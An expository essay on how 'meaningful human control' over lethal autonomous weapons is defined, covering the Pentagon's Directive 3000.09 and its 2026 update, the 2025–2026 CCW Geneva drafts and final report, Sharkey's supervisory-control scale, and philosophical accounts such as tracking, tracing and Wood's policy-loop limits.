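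The rules also do not apply to cyber weapons or mines. They bind only the Pentagon, so they do not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch (2023) noted had played an active part in armed drone operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the general duty to allow for human judgment would still apply.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group that advises on which weapons need review, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

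### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 version was still in force on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review every year after that. The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop a contract term that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons.

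The memorandum only roughly describes what the update should contain. It mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, with commanders remaining responsible and accountable. It also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This definition is closer to operator oversight than to human judgment. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the directive's clause on judgment.

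In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assessed the order. Horowitz, a political scientist who had run the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, saw more continuity than change. He thought an update made sense given the pace of the technology, but said that everything depended on its substance, which was not yet public. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to write the revised rules into law. Congress was already working on the subject, and in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in the Senate.

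The update was still pending in late July, and its 90-day deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the American standard.

### Control without judgment

The United States has told other governments that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges in this area", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The main US argument, set out in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, is that a person can have control without using judgment. For example, an operator who can aim, redirect and stop a weapon at any moment has full control over it, but uses almost no judgment if they reflexively press a button to approve every strike it recommends.

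A Phalanx crew, by contrast, does not control the gun's individual shots, but the captain may have thought carefully about whether to switch it on, knowing which airliners and friendly helicopters were likely to pass and how the gun would respond to them. On the American view, this captain does better than the operator with the button.

Hardly anyone on the other side holds the view this argument refutes, that it is enough for a human to press the button. Moyes chose the word "meaningful" to rule out a person who does only that. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has argued for a ban, used a similar case, in which someone sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. Campaigners and the American government agree that this person's role is inadequate, but campaigners conclude that control must include understanding, while the American government concludes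 that "control" is the wrong word.

The deeper disagreement is over "appropriate". The United States holds that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and that computers may perform some functions better than people. This is plainly sensible for a fast defensive gun, but it also means that the appropriate amount of judgment about a particular target might be none, if somebody has exercised enough judgment about the launch. "Meaningful" is no more precise, but Moyes wanted states to decide together what it means, while the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to the department that wants the weapon.

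Some American allies mix the two vocabularies. British defence policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and in related doctrine Britain commits to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

### Three components drawn from existing practice

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) is the most careful attempt to define the campaigners' phrase in terms that armed forces could accept. Horowitz and Scharre wrote it at the Center for a New American Security. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, and Horowitz later oversaw its revision.

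They looked at how people control existing weapons and found great variety. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the raid, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the room is a fighter. All of these decisions matter, and it would be arbitrary to call only one of them the point of control. At least thirty countries had defensive systems like Phalanx, which people control without pressing a button for each target.

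Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its users, so that people have effective control over its use.

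The first component excludes the person with the light bulb. The second requires that an operator have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, which is less than everything that could be known about the target area. The third explains how somebody can control a weapon they cannot call back. A soldier can do nothing more about a homing missile after firing it, but if they know from tests and training how it behaves in those conditions, they could choose the right moment to fire.

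The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that Sharkey helped to found, had already proposed a stricter standard. It told diplomats in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled once it leaves a sling.

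This is a fair criticism of the word "full", but their own method also has a weakness. A definition built to allow the weapons already in uncontroversial use could hardly be used to criticize current practice. Also, a soldier who cannot call back a sling-stone at least knows whom they threw it at, while the user of a Harpy, which selects its own target, has to predict what it will find.

The second component is meant to address that difference, because an operator who cannot tell whether an attack will be lawful should not launch it. But the Red Cross and Sari disagree about whether a person can judge the lawfulness of a strike without knowing its target, and the three components do not resolve that disagreement. Horowitz and Scharre also declined to settle whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way to ensure that people obey the existing ones.

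### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose and attack targets, argues that nobody in an ordinary air campaign controls a weapon alone, because the work is spread over many people and several stages. She therefore objects to the way both camps tend to frame the debate, as a question of how much control one operator has over one weapon.

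A strike on a fixed target, such as an ammunition store, shows how this works. Analysts identify the building and gather evidence about its use. Specialists choose a bomb and a fuse and estimate the likely harm to civilians, lawyers give advice, and a commander approves the attack. The pilot then takes off with a set of coordinates and may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the building. If meaningful control had to lie with the person who releases the weapon, many ordinary strikes without autonomous weapons would lack it. Ekelhof concludes that control belongs to the whole process, and that people who want to protect it should ask what a new machine changes at each stage.

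Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, looks at earlier decisions in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. She imagines a drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before the vehicle reaches a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when time is about to run out, so the drone fires on its own and kills six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks it should also ask about the developers who set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and the planner who approved its use there and gave it the power to strike. She argues that a debate about the last fifteen seconds will miss most of these people's contributions, though she does not claim that the contributions add up to meaningful control.

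When several people share control, each may hold someone else responsible. Horowitz and Scharre answered that each person remains accountable for their own part, and that relying on a colleague's decision does not permit "blind trust or abrogating moral judgment". That answer works for the ammunition store because, although the pilot did not examine the building, an analyst did, a commander approved the attack on it, and an investigator could question both of them.

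With the Harpy, by contrast, people at every stage may have done their jobs well without anyone examining the radar that it eventually hits. Ekelhof's account shows that the person who decides on the target need not be the one at the end of the process, but it does not show that the process can do without such a person. The strict view could be restated to accommodate her point by requiring that somebody, at some stage, decide on each attack.

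### Grades of operator oversight

Operator oversight concerns one person in that process, the trained supervisor, who must be able to intervene in time to make a difference. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon provides a useful standard for this timing, since it requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator does not have to choose the targets, and an operator who never intervenes can still meet the requirement, because it concerns the ability to intervene.

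This covers a wide range of arrangements. A guide from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots distinguishes them using Noel Sharkey's scale of supervisory control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted. Sharkey's verdicts are much harsher than theirs, and the gap between his verdicts and the Pentagon's is even wider.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
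|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| 4 | Has a short time in which to veto the attack | Unacceptable | Autonomous but supervised; senior review, with exemptions mainly for defence against equipment |
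| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable | Autonomous, senior review for any lethal weapon |

Levels 1 to 4 all count as operator oversight, but Sharkey rejects levels 3 and 4. He draws on psychology that distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning, and he thinks a decision to attack needs the slow kind. At level 1, the operator has to reason slowly because there is no suggestion to rely on. At level 2, the operator can still reason slowly, but only with enough time and few distractions. Sharkey is especially wary of ranked lists because a busy operator will tend to choose the top item.

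In his view, level 3 fails because of automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for evidence against an answer that a program has offered, which experiments with a simulated missile-control display had suggested. Level 4 adds time pressure, and an operator who is unsure and does nothing allows the attack, whereas at level 3 the target would survive. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in Additional Protocol I that a person must be presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

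Sharkey's point about defaults is his best, and it holds whatever the experiments show about bias. His distinction between levels 2 and 3 is weaker. A list with only one target is level 3, and a list of five is also level 3 in practice if the operator always picks the first. The scale sorts weapons by the operator's formal powers, but Sharkey cares about whether the operator deliberates. An unhurried officer at level 3 with live video and the authority to refuse may deliberate more than a rushed one at level 2.

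Under a literal reading of the scale, Phalanx would also be unacceptable, because its crew has at most a short time to veto an attack. Sharkey avoids this by treating such guns as a separate category of automatic defences against incoming munitions. The directive and the Amoroso and Tamburrini model both make a similar exception, so there is wide agreement that level 4 is tolerable for defence against objects. The dispute is over level 3, which the Pentagon treats as ordinary semi-autonomous use and Sharkey would prohibit.

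### A veto that nobody uses

The main objection to operator oversight is that a person may have the power to intervene and never use it. Trabucco describes several ways this could happen. An operator may let a strike proceed when the display reports a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy, but hesitate if it reports a 5 per cent chance of error. A machine may work too fast for anyone to follow, especially if one person is watching a swarm. Or it may circle for hours with nothing to report, until the supervisor's attention drifts.

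Speed already makes Phalanx difficult to oversee, and faster software is bringing the same problem to slower kinds of attack. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI-assisted targeting could move too fast for the people meant to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

When an operator never uses a veto, it is also hard to tell afterwards whether they were exercising judgment. During the Swedish drone test, the backup pilot never touched the controls. He may have checked each step and agreed with it, or he may have come to trust the drone and barely watched, and the flight would have gone the same way in either case. A commander who reports that operators supervised a thousand strikes and stopped none has therefore not yet shown that any of them exercised judgment.

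Defenders of oversight answer that these are faults of training and design, which armed forces can correct. The 2023 directive contains much of that answer. An operator who has practised with a weapon's typical failures knows what to look for, and a good interface shows them when the system is about to act and on what basis. The most promising measure requires a weapon to break off or seek further input if it cannot finish its engagement within the intended time and area. An inattentive operator would then cause a missed target instead of a wrongful strike. This removes Sharkey's objection about defaults, but only for errors that the weapon can detect. The rule would not make a Harpy break off or seek input if it found a radar beside a school within its permitted area and time.

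Training and interfaces would have to catch the rest, and whether they do needs to be measured. Before a weapon enters service, the directive requires proof that its interfaces and training "allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. A weapon could pass that test even if its operators never exercised any. A better test would present operators with wrong targets under realistic time pressure and count how many they stopped. The directive does not specify such a test. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refuses to discuss its reviews of particular systems, so outsiders cannot find out whether any weapon has undergone one.

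## The text states have negotiated in Geneva

Governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to try to agree on what human control requires. This 1980 treaty limits particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. They created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, and in 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Delegates therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would become a treaty.

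From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, and a year later more than 70 did. The United States and Russia were the main obstacles.

### What the December 2025 draft required

The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). Such judgement and control is "needed" to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The draft doesn't define the phrase, but it lists measures through which states "should" put it into practice:

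- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting its types of target, its duration, its area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
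- People can deactivate it in time "and/or" it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft does not require a person to approve the target of each attack or oversee the weapon in operation, though a state could use either to comply. The human legal assessment concerns the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and a commander could make it before launch. The "and/or" allows a self-destruct timer to take the place of a supervisor with an off switch. A Harpy with a small search area, a short flight time and such a timer could satisfy the whole list with nobody watching it, if its user could anticipate what it would hit.

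Reaching Critical Will reported that at a 2025 consultation the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether states, by saying "context-appropriate", were accepting that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly and earlier.

Human judgement and control should also extend across the weapon's whole life. Before deployment, states should carry out legal reviews, test the weapon in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and guard against biased data and automation bias. They should review later modifications that significantly affect how the weapon finds and engages targets. They should provide interfaces that people can understand when using the weapon, and they must be able to investigate incidents afterwards that may have broken the law.

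The draft uses its stronger language mostly for duties that states already have. For example, it prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch criticized the draft for not explicitly banning weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The group accepted either the term "meaningful human control" or the draft's longer phrase, but it wanted the absence of such control to make a weapon illegal.

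### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Human Rights Watch also objected to the deletion of a passage from an earlier draft that had called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The group argued that human control is not meaningful without these qualities. A commander who sets a search area without knowing how the weapon will behave inside it has little control over the weapon's effects.

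The four adjectives reappeared in the draft of June 2026, and delegates argued over them again at the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September. The most detailed account, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the June draft with the final report. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already used in AI and robotics, and offered definitions suited to autonomous weapons. The representative defined traceability, for example, as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators can reconstruct them.

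Türkiye argued that nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was asking only for systems to be predictable, not absolutely predictable. Pakistan's argument was stronger, because an earlier version of the draft said "adequately" and armies already judge whether ordinary munitions are reliable enough. On 3 September the chair tried to keep the clause by specifying what each of the four concepts required, but none of the four words appears in the final report.

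### The order of three words

Delegates spent much of the September session on whether the text should refer to "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". The order matters because in the second version "human" no longer describes "control".

Pakistan had explained in 2025 why it wanted both "judgement" and "control" in the text. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. On this account a person needs both, because a commander who correctly judges that a strike has become unlawful still needs a way to prevent it. Pakistan and Portugal feared that the reversed wording would let states count control that a machine exercises without human involvement.

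Britain, Israel and others preferred the reversed wording. In the automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need, and that keeping human judgment in applying the law is critical. Israel worried that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept would suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can exercise judgment through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate.

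Much of this disagreement was narrower than it sounded, since few of these speakers would have required a sailor to approve each burst from a Phalanx. The ICRC itself told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. Canada, which preferred the original wording, also accepted that control could be indirect and could come before the attack.

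States disagreed over what people must still be able to do after launch. Singapore opposed a proposal to require that people remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could not intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason to exempt air defence, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for a munition that circles for hours, because its user would have time to call it off.

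Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, with the details varying by case. It also pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration. Canada held that the measures should depend on the context and that states were not obliged to apply all of them. On this reading, a state could apply only a few and still claim to have met the standard.

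Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, asked states to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". They appear not to have done so. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye spoke of the text's references to "control and human judgment", and 한겨레21 later wrote that the United States and others had taken out "human control".

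Türkiye stated for the record that, in its interpretation, these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Even where the text said "must", Türkiye understood it to restate only the obligations each state already had. That interpretation does not bind other states, but it shows that a government could join the consensus while believing it had accepted no new obligations.

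### What the final report left out

On 3 September, Switzerland called the chair's latest draft the minimum basis for going further, and Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable", according to the United Nations transcript. States still removed more of the draft, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The table shows how the main safeguards changed from December to the adopted text.

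| Safeguard | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Yes | No |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
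| New review after significant modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No | Yes | No |

The first deletion was the most serious for human control, because the clause would have ruled out weapons whose behavior their users cannot foresee. Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, and does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another one, which allowed autonomous weapons to be used only in accordance with international law. These objections conflict, because a clause that demands more than the law cannot merely repeat it. Austria said that the clause fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had questioned it while it was in the draft.

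The chair gave a more practical reason for removing the clause on manufacture. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he left the matter for future negotiations. The clause on mission parameters seems to have been removed later, since Türkiye was still explaining on the final afternoon how it understood such a clause.

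Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That is a fair assessment of its diplomatic value, but it gives commanders and engineers a weaker standard than the December draft, which at least called for limiting the number of engagements and keeping the mission fixed.

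### What the text covers, and whether it asks for better decisions

The report did settle on a description of the weapons. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system makes its own choice. The description covers a weapon that chooses within a category. The Pentagon's directive similarly distinguishes a column of tanks from a type of tank.

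In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari suggests that the phrase "operating together" may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. In a modern network, one sensor may spot an object, separate software may analyse the data, and any of several weapons may then fire. Under the new wording, the sensor and the software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they can feed data to one. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

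Even on Sari's reading, the text does not cover most decision-support systems, because a person still decides whether to fire. Yet these systems are the most obvious candidates for improving human decisions.

The December draft, the most detailed on these points, also doesn't require that an autonomous weapon lead its users to better ethical decisions than they would make without it. None of the changes that delegates debated in September would have added this requirement. The closest provisions are the duty to have regard for ethical considerations and the clauses on automation bias, interfaces and training, which are meant to help people understand the weapon and avoid being misled by it. An army could comply with the clause on automation bias by reducing that bias until its officers decided only as well as they had before they used the system. Showing an improvement would require comparing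 decisions made with and without the system, and the draft contains no such test. It also doesn't mention algorithm aversion.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states took up the report at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and put off deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

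*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him in the corridors. By Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by half past three.

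Jurist reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Supporters of the protocol argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

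Both sides can agree that the law applies to autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether it is specific enough. The duty to take feasible precautions, for instance, does not specify how long a commander may let a Harpy search. A treaty could set a limit, or at least oblige states to set one, but it would restrict armed forces that want to decide case by case.

Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign gave its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and again called for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant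 step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The same rule will apply to the expert group in 2027 and 2028, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding protocol when the group finishes its work.

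## Control through moral reasons or limits set in advance

The Geneva drafts let people exercise their judgment before launch, but did not explain how that judgment could control what a weapon does hours later. Philosophers have offered two explanations, and neither requires a person to watch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people control a system only if it responds to human moral reasons and somebody properly understands what it does. Wood argues that people control a weapon if they know it well and have limited it so tightly that it can do little except what they want.

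### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who both worked at Delft University of Technology, began with the older question of when people are responsible for their own actions. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to act free of causes such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an act with an ordinary causal history, as long as it came about in the right way. If responsibility required that special power, delegating a decision to a machine might always end human responsibility for the result. On the compatibilist view, a person can still be responsible when a machine is one of the causes.

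The compatibilist theory they chose is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of guidance control, published in 1998. It concerns the mechanism that produces an action, normally a person's own reasoning, and sets two conditions. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and would act on that reason, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, recognise the reason to help and know that helping is safe, but still be unable to go outside.

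The mechanism must also be the agent's own, meaning the agent has taken responsibility for it. Agents do this when they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, but someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin does, and remains responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treated the weapon as part of the mechanism. When a commander launches a Harpy, the mechanism includes the commander's reasoning, their staff and the aircraft's software, and the two conditions apply to all of these together.

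### Tracking and tracing

The first condition becomes tracking, which requires a system under meaningful human control to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test for whether a system responds in this way comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose software reports whether there are children near a target. It tracks that fact if it would report children whenever there were some and would not report them when there were none, so being right on one occasion isn't enough.

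They illustrated the difference with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

To be under meaningful human control, a weapon has to track both the facts and why they matter to the people behind it. If a commander would hold fire on learning that the figures near a target were children, the system must hold fire when they are children. The relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator's, so a weapon that sometimes acts against its operator's wishes may still be under human control. Human control does not make a weapon's use right, since people can use a system they control to pursue bad goals.

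The second condition becomes tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

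Tracing can fail even when nobody means any harm. Suppose the programmers know how bad a weapon is at recognising civilians, but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use, but poor training has led them to overestimate its accuracy. The organisation has the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no individual has both. This is a problem for Ekelhof's idea that control belongs to the whole targeting process, because the process could fail even with competent people at every stage.

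### Why weapons failed, and whose reasons count

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics such as Asaro and Sharkey that existing robots could not meet the tracking condition. These robots could not follow the reasoning that the law requires about military necessity, distinction and proportionality, or adjust to the morally relevant details of a battlefield, where some civilians may merely appear to have joined the fighting. A robot that started attacks unsupervised in such a setting would therefore be outside meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open that future weapons might meet the condition if technology and institutions improved and armed forces kept the weapons to suitable operations.

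They also did not conclude that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda had argued, much as Burri does, that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures have enough control. They agreed with Roorda that control can be exercised from far away and well in advance, but doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition just because a procedure required it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, had listed what a general would need to assess, including whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

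Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building because they believe it is a headquarters, but it is a clinic. Their belief is their motivating reason to strike, while the fact that the building is a clinic is a normative reason to hold fire.

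Veluwenkamp argued that a system must track normative reasons, and that later writers were mistaken to define tracking in terms of intentions and plans. He drew on the kind of case that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain. A drug addict responds to motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If control depended on responding to motivating reasons, the addict would be in control.

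Veluwenkamp's correction also helps with an awkward case in the original paper, in which a commander successfully carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said that this weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's wrong reasons. This implies that a callous commander controls a weapon that cannot recognise civilians, but a conscientious commander who sends the same weapon to the same town does not. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails to track in both cases, and tracing still leads to the commander who knowingly misused it.

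But normative reasons create their own difficulty. The reason not to kill children applies to the commander, the programmer and the defence minister alike, so a system that tracks it is tracking everybody's reason, and tracking cannot be used to identify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp imagined a system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, we cannot work out who is responsible from the fact that it follows that rule. Of the possible solutions, he preferred to separate the two conditions, using tracking to judge whether the system follows the right reasons and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

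Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, tried to keep the two connected. Writing about AI agents that carry out long tasks for a user, not about weapons, they argued that the relevant reasons come from the user's roles. A professor has a reason to make time for her own students that a stranger lacks, and a commander likewise has duties that come with the command. This works fairly well for armed forces, where someone nearly always holds the relevant post. But the post already identifies the commander, so tracking adds little to the question of responsibility, and Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler.

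### The thermostat

Wood, who called the demand for human control over each attack a "ban in disguise", thinks that requiring a device to track people's moral reasons also demands too much. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F. A visiting colleague with a medical condition could fall ill in a cold room. That gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. He concludes that people can have meaningful control over a device that does not track their moral reasons.

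Wood also considers a smarter thermostat, in case someone objects that an ordinary one is merely automatic. It uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. He is wearing a thick sweater when a colleague visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague is too cold. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control even if he could change the setting only in the early morning, and that he failed in his obligations, perhaps just because he forgot. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, because weapons execute processes and do not make decisions.

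The example shows that someone can be responsible for a device that cannot respond to moral reasons. Veluwenkamp could accept that, since he thinks responsibility depends only on tracing. The example is a weaker objection to the tracking condition itself, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply that condition to people and devices together, and even include their surroundings. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under control if it drives on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane. Wood and his thermostat together can respond to the colleague's illness as long as Wood can reach the dial.

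Wood's second example is a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. They do not control where the bullets land, but he thinks they plainly have meaningful control over the gun and are using it with criminal negligence. Few people who ask for meaningful human control would be satisfied with this kind of control. The Geneva drafts were about controlling a weapon's effects, and a standard the blind shooter meets would protect nobody. Wood's own account of autonomous weapons is stricter. He says competence is key, and that users should know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and narrow the possible outcomes.

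### Limits that fit the weapon's weaknesses

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, where the weapon executes them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop, where each limit they set narrows what the weapon can do.

The most basic limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. A drone without an ordinary camera can't select people by skin colour. A timer can deactivate it after an hour. Within these limits, the user chooses where and when to send the drone and which sensor readings count as a target.

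Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar and also listens for engines and senses vibrations in the ground. It can reliably tell a tank from a car. It cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle, which are also big, loud and heavy. He does not conclude that nobody may use it. Instead, the commander works around the weakness:

1. Place. The weapon stays away from construction sites, and from farmland where heavy machines are likely to be working.
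2. Time. If the enemy's tanks are in farmland, the commander might send the weapon at night, when Wood expects the tanks to be there but not the farmers.
3. Target profile. Once these limits have made civilian machines unlikely, the profile can be as simple as the right shape, loud and heavy.
4. Sensors. Where military and civilian vehicles mix, the commander can add a camera and require every sensor to agree before the weapon strikes. They can also load a list of markings that it must never attack.

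The settings also depend on the terrain. A tank causes little vibration on soft ground, so requiring a match from the vibration sensor could prevent the weapon from attacking. Wood would let the commander switch that sensor off. The weapon would then have one fewer check against a mistake, so the commander would need to compensate elsewhere.

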